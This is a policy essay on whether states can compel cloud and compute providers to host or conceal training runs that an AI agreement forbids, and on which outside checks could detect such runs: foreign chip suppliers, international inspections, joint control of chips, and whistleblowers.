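The home government did not do the punishing in either case. A foreign state can punish a provider if the provider or its owner wants something that state controls. But the foreign state will also want other things from the violator, as the United States wanted Turkey's help with the ceasefire. A large state that broke an AI agreement could offer a foreign government a great deal to drop its case against one cloud company.

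### How a state controls a provider

A state-compellable provider is one that its host state can order to serve a customer, hand over data or keep silent. Nearly every provider is compellable to some degree, so it is more useful to ask what kind of control the state has.

Some states own their providers. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up the AI and data-center company Humain in 2025, with the crown prince as chairman. In the United Arab Emirates, the national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairs G42, which builds some of the region's largest data centers. Managers at these companies would rarely need a written order to know what the state wanted. State ownership does not always bring this much influence. Norway owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor but largely leaves the business to its board.

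A state can legally compel private companies too, and a court may be able to review the order. Informal pressure is harder to challenge because there may be no order to show a judge. In December 2010, Amazon's cloud business stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which was publishing American diplomatic cables, a day after a senator's staff contacted the company. Amazon said that WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service. Outsiders still cannot tell how much the contact influenced Amazon's decision. A state that wanted a provider to serve a customer could contact the company in the same way.

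A provider may also depend on government contracts. *USA Today* reported in 2006 that the telephone company Qwest had declined to give the National Security Agency its customers' call records, and that the agency had suggested Qwest might lose future classified work as a result. A hyperscaler with large defense contracts has similar reasons to cooperate, though it can afford to lose those contracts, unlike a small AI cloud whose main customer is the army.

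### What national laws allow

The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organization and citizen to support the state's intelligence work and keep its secrets. Intelligence agencies may require a company's help, inspect its records and take over its sites, buildings and communications equipment, though they must return what they take and pay for any losses. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

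The same law requires the agencies to act lawfully and respect people's rights. Anyone can report an abuse of power to the authorities, who must investigate it and tell the person who complained the result. The law does not provide for a court hearing before a company has to comply.

In *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, Tanner (2017) criticizes the law's duties as ill-defined and open-ended. The law does not specify whether training a model for the army would count as intelligence work, and few compute providers would want to test the question. An older security law, which China Justice Observer summarizes, also requires citizens and organizations to give security agencies and the relevant military bodies "necessary support and assistance".

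The US government's powers come from several statutes. The Defense Production Act, whose main provisions Congress must renew every few years, lets the president require a company to accept defense contracts and fill them before all others. Willful refusal is punishable by up to a year in prison. The Pentagon could use the act to claim the 100,000 chips in the example.

US law also lets a special court order a company to help with surveillance and keep it secret. The FBI can demand basic customer records through a national security letter, which needs no advance approval from a judge and usually comes with a gag order. These powers are for getting information about other people, so they would not cover the Pentagon's own training run. The government would more likely hide the run by classifying the contract, and an employee who disclosed it could go to prison.

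American companies can challenge such orders in court, but this takes time. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills, but the ruling came eight weeks after he seized them. In 2007 Yahoo challenged a secret order for its users' data in the surveillance court. It lost the next year, after the government had asked for fines of $250,000 a day. The public did not learn that the company was Yahoo until 2013. The defense ministry's run would take 29 days, so it could finish before a court ruled.

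European governments can also take control of companies. In September 2025 a Dutch minister used a 1952 law on the supply of goods to gain the power to block harmful decisions by Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and put nearly all of the owner's votes under an independent administrator, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026).

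| | How the state can get a provider's help | How it can keep the help secret | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Intelligence agencies can require assistance and take over sites | Everyone must keep the secrets of intelligence work | The authorities, after a complaint |
| United States | The president can put defense contracts first, and a court can order help with surveillance | Gag orders and classified contracts | Courts, some of which sit in secret |
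| Netherlands | A minister can block company decisions that threaten supplies | The Nexperia measures became public | Courts |
| Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Senior members of the ruling families chair leading providers | Instructions from the chairman | No parliament can overrule the ruler |

Companies have the best chance to resist in the Netherlands and the United States, where they can argue their case before a judge. But any of these states could probably get a domestic provider to host a month-long run. The differences between the states affect how many people would know about the run and how soon one of those people could object.

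A state can also make it unlawful to refuse a customer on another country's behalf. On May 2, 2026, China's commerce ministry issued the first such order under rules from 2021, forbidding anyone in China to carry out American sanctions against five Chinese oil refineries. According to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), the order binds the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies as well as Chinese companies. Companies can apply for an exemption, and Fortune (2026) reports that they may get one if complying would cause them exceptional hardship. A similar European Union law from 1996 forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran.

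Private lawsuits add to the risk. Haiyue, a state-controlled Chinese energy company, tried to send about $40 million to a Hong Kong company through two American banks, which never completed the transfers. The recipient later came under US sanctions. Morrison Foerster reports that Haiyue has sued the banks' subsidiaries in Beijing and Shanghai for the money, and both cases are pending. A foreign cloud company that cut off a Chinese customer at another government's request might face a similar claim.

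### What Microsoft could refuse

The best recent example of a provider refusing a state customer is Microsoft's refusal of an Israeli military intelligence unit, though the case concerned surveillance rather than AI training. On August 6, 2025, *The Guardian* reported that the unit, Unit 8200, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale. According to Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, intelligence sources had told the newspaper's reporters that the unit turned to Microsoft because it lacked the infrastructure to store that much data itself. Much of the data was in the Netherlands.

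Microsoft opened a review and on September 25 shut off some of the ministry's storage and AI services, without reading any of the ministry's files. Smith explains in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company relied on its own business records, including evidence of how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands. Providers would use the same sort of records to enforce a limit on operations.

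A company under Israeli control would have found this much harder. Microsoft's headquarters could overrule its staff in Israel. Some of them had felt torn between the company and the army, according to *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026). Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were reservists. Senior people at Microsoft worried that some local staff had not been fully open about what they knew. The head of the Israeli business has since left, and Microsoft is reviewing how it manages employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments.

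Local staff are a weak point for any foreign provider. In NCSC (2023), an American counterintelligence agency warned that Chinese security laws may compel Chinese employees of US companies to assist with intelligence work. A foreign provider that wants to stay free to refuse would benefit from having someone outside the host state read the usage records.

Microsoft's refusal also came late, 50 days after the newspaper report, which relied partly on sources outside the company. Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* reports that the unit seems to have already moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of that report, and that it planned to use Amazon's cloud. Israeli officials told local media that the army had lost no operational capability.

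A training run's files would be easier to move than the unit's data, but the training would be harder to continue elsewhere. If the unit's transfer took five days, it moved about 1,600 terabytes a day. At that rate, the customer could move a half-trained model with a trillion parameters in 13 minutes, because it takes up only around 14 terabytes, including the extra numbers needed to resume training. But the customer would then need another 100,000 chips, which are much scarcer than storage. Withdrawing compute should therefore hurt a state more than withdrawing storage did, unless it has spare chips of its own.

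Microsoft chose how far to restrict its services. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that it still supplies the Israeli ministry with software, cloud and AI services. Microsoft is also a domestic provider in the United States, where the government could respond to a refusal of service with an order under the Defense Production Act.

Berger expects that if such cutoffs become common, security agencies may stop relying on private companies, particularly foreign ones. A state that planned to break an AI agreement would have the same reason to use a domestic provider from the start. Foreign providers' freedom to refuse is then most useful against states that cannot build enough capacity at home, and it may push other states to try to build their own.

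### What a provider's silence is worth

Even a provider willing to send a report out of the country may be legally barred from doing so. On May 15, 2026, China forbade everyone on its territory to help the European Commission investigate subsidies to Nuctech, a maker of security scanners. The Commission had reportedly demanded extensive information from Chinese banks. A government could similarly forbid providers to share a data center's usage records. But China never agreed to the European subsidy rules, whereas the parties to an AI agreement would have accepted some exchange of information. The agreement could expressly forbid members to block that exchange.

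If no report arrives, the other states have to decide what the silence means. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the host state has a forbidden run under way. An independent provider would report 70% of such runs and never raise a false alarm. Let *v* be the chance of a violation before anyone hears from the provider and *r* the share of violations it reports. After silence, the chance of a violation is

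*v*(1 − *r*) / (*v*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *v*).

With these figures it is 0.03 / 0.93, or about 3%. Silence from the independent provider is good news.

A provider that must stay silent says nothing whether or not there is a violation. In that case *r* is zero, and the chance stays at 10%. In practice the other states may not know whether a violating host would gag its provider:

| Chance that a violating host gags its provider | Violations the provider reports | Chance of a violation, given silence |
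|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 3.2% |
| 25% | 52.5% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 35% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 7% | 9.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 10% |

Adding more domestic gatekeepers would not help much, because the order that gags the cloud company can gag them too. If a landlord also watched the site and would independently report 70% of violations, silence from both would lower the chance of a violation to 1%. If both are gagged, the chance is 10% again, however many other gagged companies are added. A foreign contractor that notices only 30% of violations but can speak freely would lower it to about 7%.

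Written assurances from a provider that the state can compel have the same weakness, because a state that can order silence can probably also order a clean report. Some internet companies have tried to get around gag orders with a "warrant canary", a regular public statement that they have received no secret orders. If the statement stops, readers can infer that the company may have received one. A large cloud company receives too many surveillance orders to make such a statement truthfully, but it could state each month that it has hosted no unregistered run above the threshold. The host state might order it to keep publishing that statement after it becomes false, and American courts have not settled whether a government can compel a company to lie like this.

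Reports from a provider that the host state can compel are still useful when that state wants to stop private violators. It then has no reason to stop its providers from reporting them, so the providers' silence about the forty-person company is still informative. The other states should have much less confidence in the same reports as evidence of what the host state itself is doing.

Gatekeeper duties also create witnesses and records. Engineers who run a 29-day job know that it happened, and the usage records may outlast the government that ordered it. The phone-call archive became public because people who knew about it talked to journalists. A state can reduce the risk of exposure by using its own military data centers, where no commercial gatekeeper would be involved.

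### When a state answers for a company

If the other states find out about the run, the host state may blame the provider. International law has rules for when a company's conduct counts as the state's own. The standard statement of these rules is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts rely on them heavily.

Under these articles, a state is responsible for what its own bodies do, including its army. It is also responsible for what a company does when exercising governmental authority under the state's law, or when acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. State ownership alone is not enough, so a forbidden run that Humain hosted purely to make money would not automatically count as Saudi Arabia's.

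The test for control is strict. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered abuses by the contras, Nicaraguan rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and equipped. The court did not hold the United States responsible for the abuses themselves, because nobody had shown that it had effective control over the operations in which they occurred. By that standard, paying for a data center and supplying its chips would not make a state responsible for every run inside it.

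When a state orders a provider to host a run that the agreement forbids, attribution is legally simple because ordering the run and gagging the provider are both acts of the state. It is harder to prove that the order exists.

A state can also be responsible for a lack of due diligence, which means failing to take the steps a reasonable state would have taken to stop someone else's act. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid them, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The court also allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence, since Albania controlled the territory where the proof would be. States trying to prove what happened inside a closed data center could make the same argument.

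*From Compute to Coercion* applies states' duty of due diligence to compute. A state would meet this duty by regulating cloud companies, for example by making them identify customers, keep records and suspend access in defined cases. The paper does not argue that the companies themselves owe a general duty under international law. How much a state has to do would depend on factors such as the severity and likelihood of the harm, what the state knew and how much control it had over the infrastructure. On this view, gatekeeper duties are evidence that a state is trying to meet its obligation, and their absence in a country with many large data centers would count against the state.

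The parties could avoid much of this argument when they draft the agreement. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. An AI agreement could similarly make each state responsible for any unregistered run above the threshold on its territory. States would then have a stronger reason to supervise their providers, but some might refuse to sign because a well-hidden private run could put them in breach.

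### A state that looks away

The hardest case is a state that fails to stop a violation it did not order. Suppose a leading developer, privately owned and popular at home, starts an unregistered run. Its cloud provider reports the operation count to the national authority, as the law requires. The authority does not reply, and the run continues.

An outsider cannot easily tell why the authority has not acted. It may be short of staff, doubt the provider's figures, or understand that the government wants the model. No one has forbidden the provider to speak out or to refuse. But because it reported the run, it has probably earned the protection of a safe harbor, so liability gives it no reason to stop the run, and it will lose a valuable customer if it goes further than its own regulator.

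A single case seldom shows whether a state is unable or unwilling to act, but a pattern may. If the authority answers nineteen reports within two days but never answers the twentieth, which concerns the country's best-known developer, the reason is probably not a lack of staff. To spot such a pattern, the other states need to know when each report arrived and when the authority answered it. The agreement could require providers to send a copy of each report, with the customer's name removed, to an international secretariat. This would work only while the host state let the copies through, but the other states could treat a sudden gap as a warning.

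A state's later conduct can make a private act its own. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect it. The International Court of Justice treated the occupation as Iran's own act once Ayatollah Khomeini had endorsed it. A government that knowingly takes over a forbidden model for its army would be in a similar position.

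The law can also make it harder for a state to tolerate a violation quietly. After a report, the provider would have to pause the run within a fixed time, perhaps 24 hours, unless the authority gave written permission to continue. The deadline has to be short because the largest sites can perform 10^26 operations in four days. A state that wanted the run to continue would have to issue the permission in an official's name. The permission would be an act of the state, and the provider would have a copy.

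## Checks that do not depend on the host state

Written permission to continue a forbidden run is useful to other states only if they learn of it and can respond. If the host state's regulator won't help, those states might turn to foreign suppliers, international inspectors, operators abroad or under joint control, or provider employees who report to an outside body.

### Suppliers outside the violator's control

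Most states that could host a forbidden run buy their chips abroad. Foreign suppliers can withhold further chips, spare parts, software updates and repairs from a violator, and their own governments can punish them if they keep supplying it.

The United States can also restrict suppliers in other countries. Export controls ordinarily cover goods that leave a country's territory, but the American foreign direct product rule extends them to goods made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment comes from such technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the United States can forbid a Taiwanese foundry to sell a chip to a Chinese customer. It used the rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a later expansion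 to more foreign-made items, in a package that also tightened controls on high-bandwidth memory. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule keeps the worldwide scope for advanced chips.

Under the November rule, BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from them, require new licenses for their chips, or downgrade their status in the export control system. It may also blacklist the people and companies involved.

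Threats to cut off a country's chip supply should work best against a government that ignores reports of violations. Such a government may not mind if a popular developer escapes a fine, but it would mind if every data center in the country lost its supply of chips. Carrying out the threats would also hurt companies that had done nothing wrong, and it is too early to know whether the US Bureau of Industry and Security will do so.

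Withholding supplies has much less effect on chips that a state already has. Suppose the defense ministry's 100,000 H100s fail at a rate of 10% a year and it can't replace any. After five years it would still have about 59,000, enough to perform 10^26 operations in 49 days. The state would fall far behind its rivals, but it could still break a ban that sets a fixed threshold. Chip factories are more vulnerable, because their most complex machines need regular servicing by the maker's engineers.

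### How domestic chipmaking erodes the leverage

China is the main test of this leverage because it is building its own supply chain. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia, and that its newest chip is half as fast as an H100. If that speed is typical, Huawei's output would equal about 750,000 H100s. That is small compared with Nvidia's output, but it could support about 30 simultaneous runs the size of the forty-person company's.

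Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put its operating capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. DeepSeek is planning a site of similar capacity in the same region, with at least 160,000 Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

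| Site | H100-equivalents | Days to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | about 1.1 million | under 3 |
| Horinger | 81,000 (range 36,000 to 141,000) | 36 (range 21 to 80) |
| DeepSeek's planned site | about 80,000 | 36 |

These times assume that developers use Huawei's chips as efficiently as Nvidia's, which may be too optimistic. Even if the Chinese sites took twice as long, they could break the ban within three months, using chips that no foreign supplier could take back. The United States therefore has much more leverage to keep China behind the leading developers than to keep it below 10^26 operations.

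High-bandwidth memory is probably the best remaining pressure point. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that China's advanced factories could make tens of millions of Huawei's AI dies a year if they made nothing else. Memory is the tighter limit, and China has only begun to make it in quantity. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But it also expects Nvidia to get much more computing out of each gigabyte, and Somala and Bye think Huawei will still be about four years behind in 2030.

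The supplier state also has to decide whether to sell in the meantime. If it sells nothing, it can't threaten to cut off sales, and the buyer has a strong reason to build its own industry. But heavy sales would give away much of the supplier's lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) concludes that export controls can buy time but may not contain the technology permanently.

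Supply leverage fails altogether when the supplier state is the violator. If the Pentagon ran the forbidden job on American chips in Virginia, no other government could use the foreign direct product rule against it. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could withhold new chips, memory and chipmaking machines, but the United States already has more than enough chips for the job, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defense.

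### International inspection of data centers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that wants to halt work toward AI much smarter than humans, has published a full draft treaty centered on inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the ban on unregistered runs. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its executive council, which other states could later join.

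The draft would require every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared building within 120 days. Compute providers would declare their jobs and admit inspectors, who could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some jobs to check the declarations. A run that needed approval could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had agreed in writing. If the coalition's technical body could not establish what the chips were doing, the provider would have to turn them off.

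Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared data center. Vendors could sell fairly freely within the coalition but would normally have to refuse buyers outside it. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's consent, even between members, because a factory can supply a state for many years after the state leaves the agreement. The draft also restricts research into faster or more efficient chips, which is a large part of a chip designer's business.

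Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. That detection ability is nearly good enough for a ban at 10^26 operations, because a site with 10,000 would need 289 days to reach the threshold. The same site would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 in less than three days, so the draft has to cover far smaller clusters.

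The Horinger estimate illustrates what outsiders can learn without permission. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and worked out how much computing equipment the units could cool. They could tell that fans were turning at some buildings, but not what the chips were computing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* separates methods a state can use alone, such as remote sensing, from those that require the host state to admit inspectors.

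The number of sites is another difficulty. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks more than 1,000 data centers in China, run by over 60 companies, and reports that published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. Doing the same at 1,000 data centers would take 2,000 people with rare technical skills. Many of these sites probably have few AI chips, but inspectors would have to confirm that.

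### What inspectors would check inside

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, examines how to verify computing jobs that use thousands of chips for months. It describes six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

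In a check that uses sensors, a provider would first declare its jobs and keep enough data to repeat parts of them. Inspectors would rerun a sample on a small "trusted cluster" that both sides had secured, and check that the results matched. They would then use the sensors' power readings to check that the declared jobs accounted for all the building's computing, much as an authority could use customers' bills.

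Measurement error limits this method at the biggest sites. If inspectors could account for only 95% of the computing at a site with 700,000 H100-equivalents, the remaining 5% could still perform 10^26 operations in 83 days. Inspectors would need better sensors or a second source of evidence, such as the traffic between chips.

Chip vendors would have to build security features that record what each chip has done. A Chinese inspector would have little reason to trust such a record from an American chip, and an American inspector would have the same doubt about one from a Huawei chip. Baker and colleagues therefore want vendors to use open designs that both sides can examine, and they want inspectors to be able to check that a finished chip matches its design. They expect states to find ways around all the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

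*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states could verify data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. Providers would have to accept verification hardware in their buildings, and the states would need a data center that both sides had verified.

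Foreign inspection is most promising when a state ignores a prohibited training run, because the inspectors would see the run even though the national authority had not acted on it. A state that ordered the run can refuse to let them in. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Other states would then know that something was wrong, though the run could continue.

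The draft treaty is weak here because its surprise visits, called challenge inspections, require consensus on the executive council. The United States or China could therefore veto a visit to its own data center. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, but no member is known to have requested one since the convention took effect in 1997.

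Once a challenge inspection is approved, the host state would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, but the defense ministry's 100,000 H100s would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in seven hours. Inspections could therefore reveal a violation but would often come too late to prevent it, so continuous monitoring matters more.

### Computing abroad or under joint control

A state can't force a provider to host a forbidden run if the provider and its chips are both in another country. The draft treaty would use this to manage countries outside the coalition, which could not normally buy AI chips but could still rent monitored ones in member states. The American rule of November 2026 restricts both sales and rentals to Chinese companies. The draft's approach seems better for an AI agreement, because outsiders would have less reason to build their own chips and the authorities could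 count the operations they performed on rented ones.

Foreign hosting works best for states with little compute of their own. Larger states are unlikely to send military work abroad, and the operator would still answer to the state where it keeps the chips.

Joint ownership doesn't prevent a host state from giving an organization orders. Banks around the world own the payment network SWIFT, which has its headquarters in Belgium. After September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain transaction records from SWIFT's data center in Virginia, and the public learned of it only in 2006. SWIFT later moved its records of payments within Europe out of the United States. In 2012, a European Union law made it disconnect Iranian banks. In both cases, a government could give SWIFT orders because its servers or headquarters were on that government's territory.

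Splitting a jointly owned cluster among several countries would help only if each part were very small. To keep a seized site from reaching 10^26 operations in under a year, each site could have no more than about 8,000 H100-equivalents, so a cluster of 700,000 would have to be split across nearly 90 sites.

The owners could instead rely on chips that stop unless they regularly receive permission. Suppose the chips needed a new permit every day, signed by both the host state and a foreign partner. If the host seized a site with 100,000 H100s just after a renewal, it could perform only about 3.5% of 10^26 operations before the chips stopped. This assumes the host couldn't defeat the lock, a risky assumption given Baker and colleagues' doubts about current technical methods.

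The states would also need a rule for when they disagree. Requiring both to sign every permit would let either state shut down the other's lawful work, while requiring both to approve a shutdown would let a violator block it. The draft treaty is closer to the second arrangement, since its council would decide by consensus whether to disable chips remotely. States that fear a forbidden run more than an unfair interruption should prefer the first, perhaps with a small reserve of computing power that neither state can turn off.

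Trusted clusters for checking other data centers are a more modest form of joint control than a shared site for training large models. They can be small, and their owners would not depend on them for everyday computing, so states might accept them much sooner.

### Reports from the provider's staff

A gag order on the provider may not stop its engineers from talking. Whistleblower programs are among the easiest checks to set up because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues write that how well these programs work depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those accomplices are.

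Suppose each person who knows about the run has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is 87% if 200 people know and 18% if only 20 do. A state can also lower the chance per person by choosing people it trusts. If that chance falls to 0.1%, the chance of a report is only 18% even when 200 people know.

Soviet history suggests that loyalty and fear can keep a very large group quiet. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its weapons program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a laboratory director, defected to Britain in 1989. The treaty had no international body that staff could have reported to. A forbidden training run may need fewer people and last only a month, so a report might well arrive after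 the run had finished.

Whistleblowers can face severe risks. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at an Israeli nuclear site, told a British newspaper about the country's weapons work. Israeli agents abducted him in Italy, and he spent 18 years in prison. Scher and colleagues would require states to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, provide travel documents and prohibit retaliation. Whistleblowers could report anonymously, and confidentiality agreements could not limit what they reported. These protections would do little for an engineer who was still in the country when the government found out.

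The draft also undermines its requirement that the coalition's technical body protect whistleblowers' identities, because the body must give the American and Chinese governments all the information it receives. If an engineer reported a run ordered by one of those governments, that government would receive the report, and a few details might be enough to identify the engineer. An agreement should let the body withhold a report from the accused state, at least until the engineer is safe.

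Someone also has to check the reports, since a resentful employee or a hostile intelligence service could invent one. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so a report that named the building, the dates and the number of chips would deserve priority over a general suspicion. Staff who read the usage records from outside the host state could supply those details without having to flee it first.

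### Which check works against which violator

| Check | Private violator | State that looks away | State that directs the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign suppliers withhold goods | Weak if it rents chips already installed | Strong if the state needs imported chips | Slows future growth; fails against a state with enough chips of its own, and against a supplier state |
| International inspection | Strong at declared sites | Strong, because inspectors do not rely on the national authority | Can reveal a violation if the state admits inspectors; cannot force it to stop |
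| Hosting abroad or joint control | Strong if the operator checks its customers | Strong while the chips are outside the state's control | Strong for states without their own chips; otherwise depends on locks that the state cannot defeat |
| Staff reports to an outside body | Useful, especially if the provider is hiding the run | Strong if other states act on the report | May be the only warning, but often late and dangerous for the person reporting |
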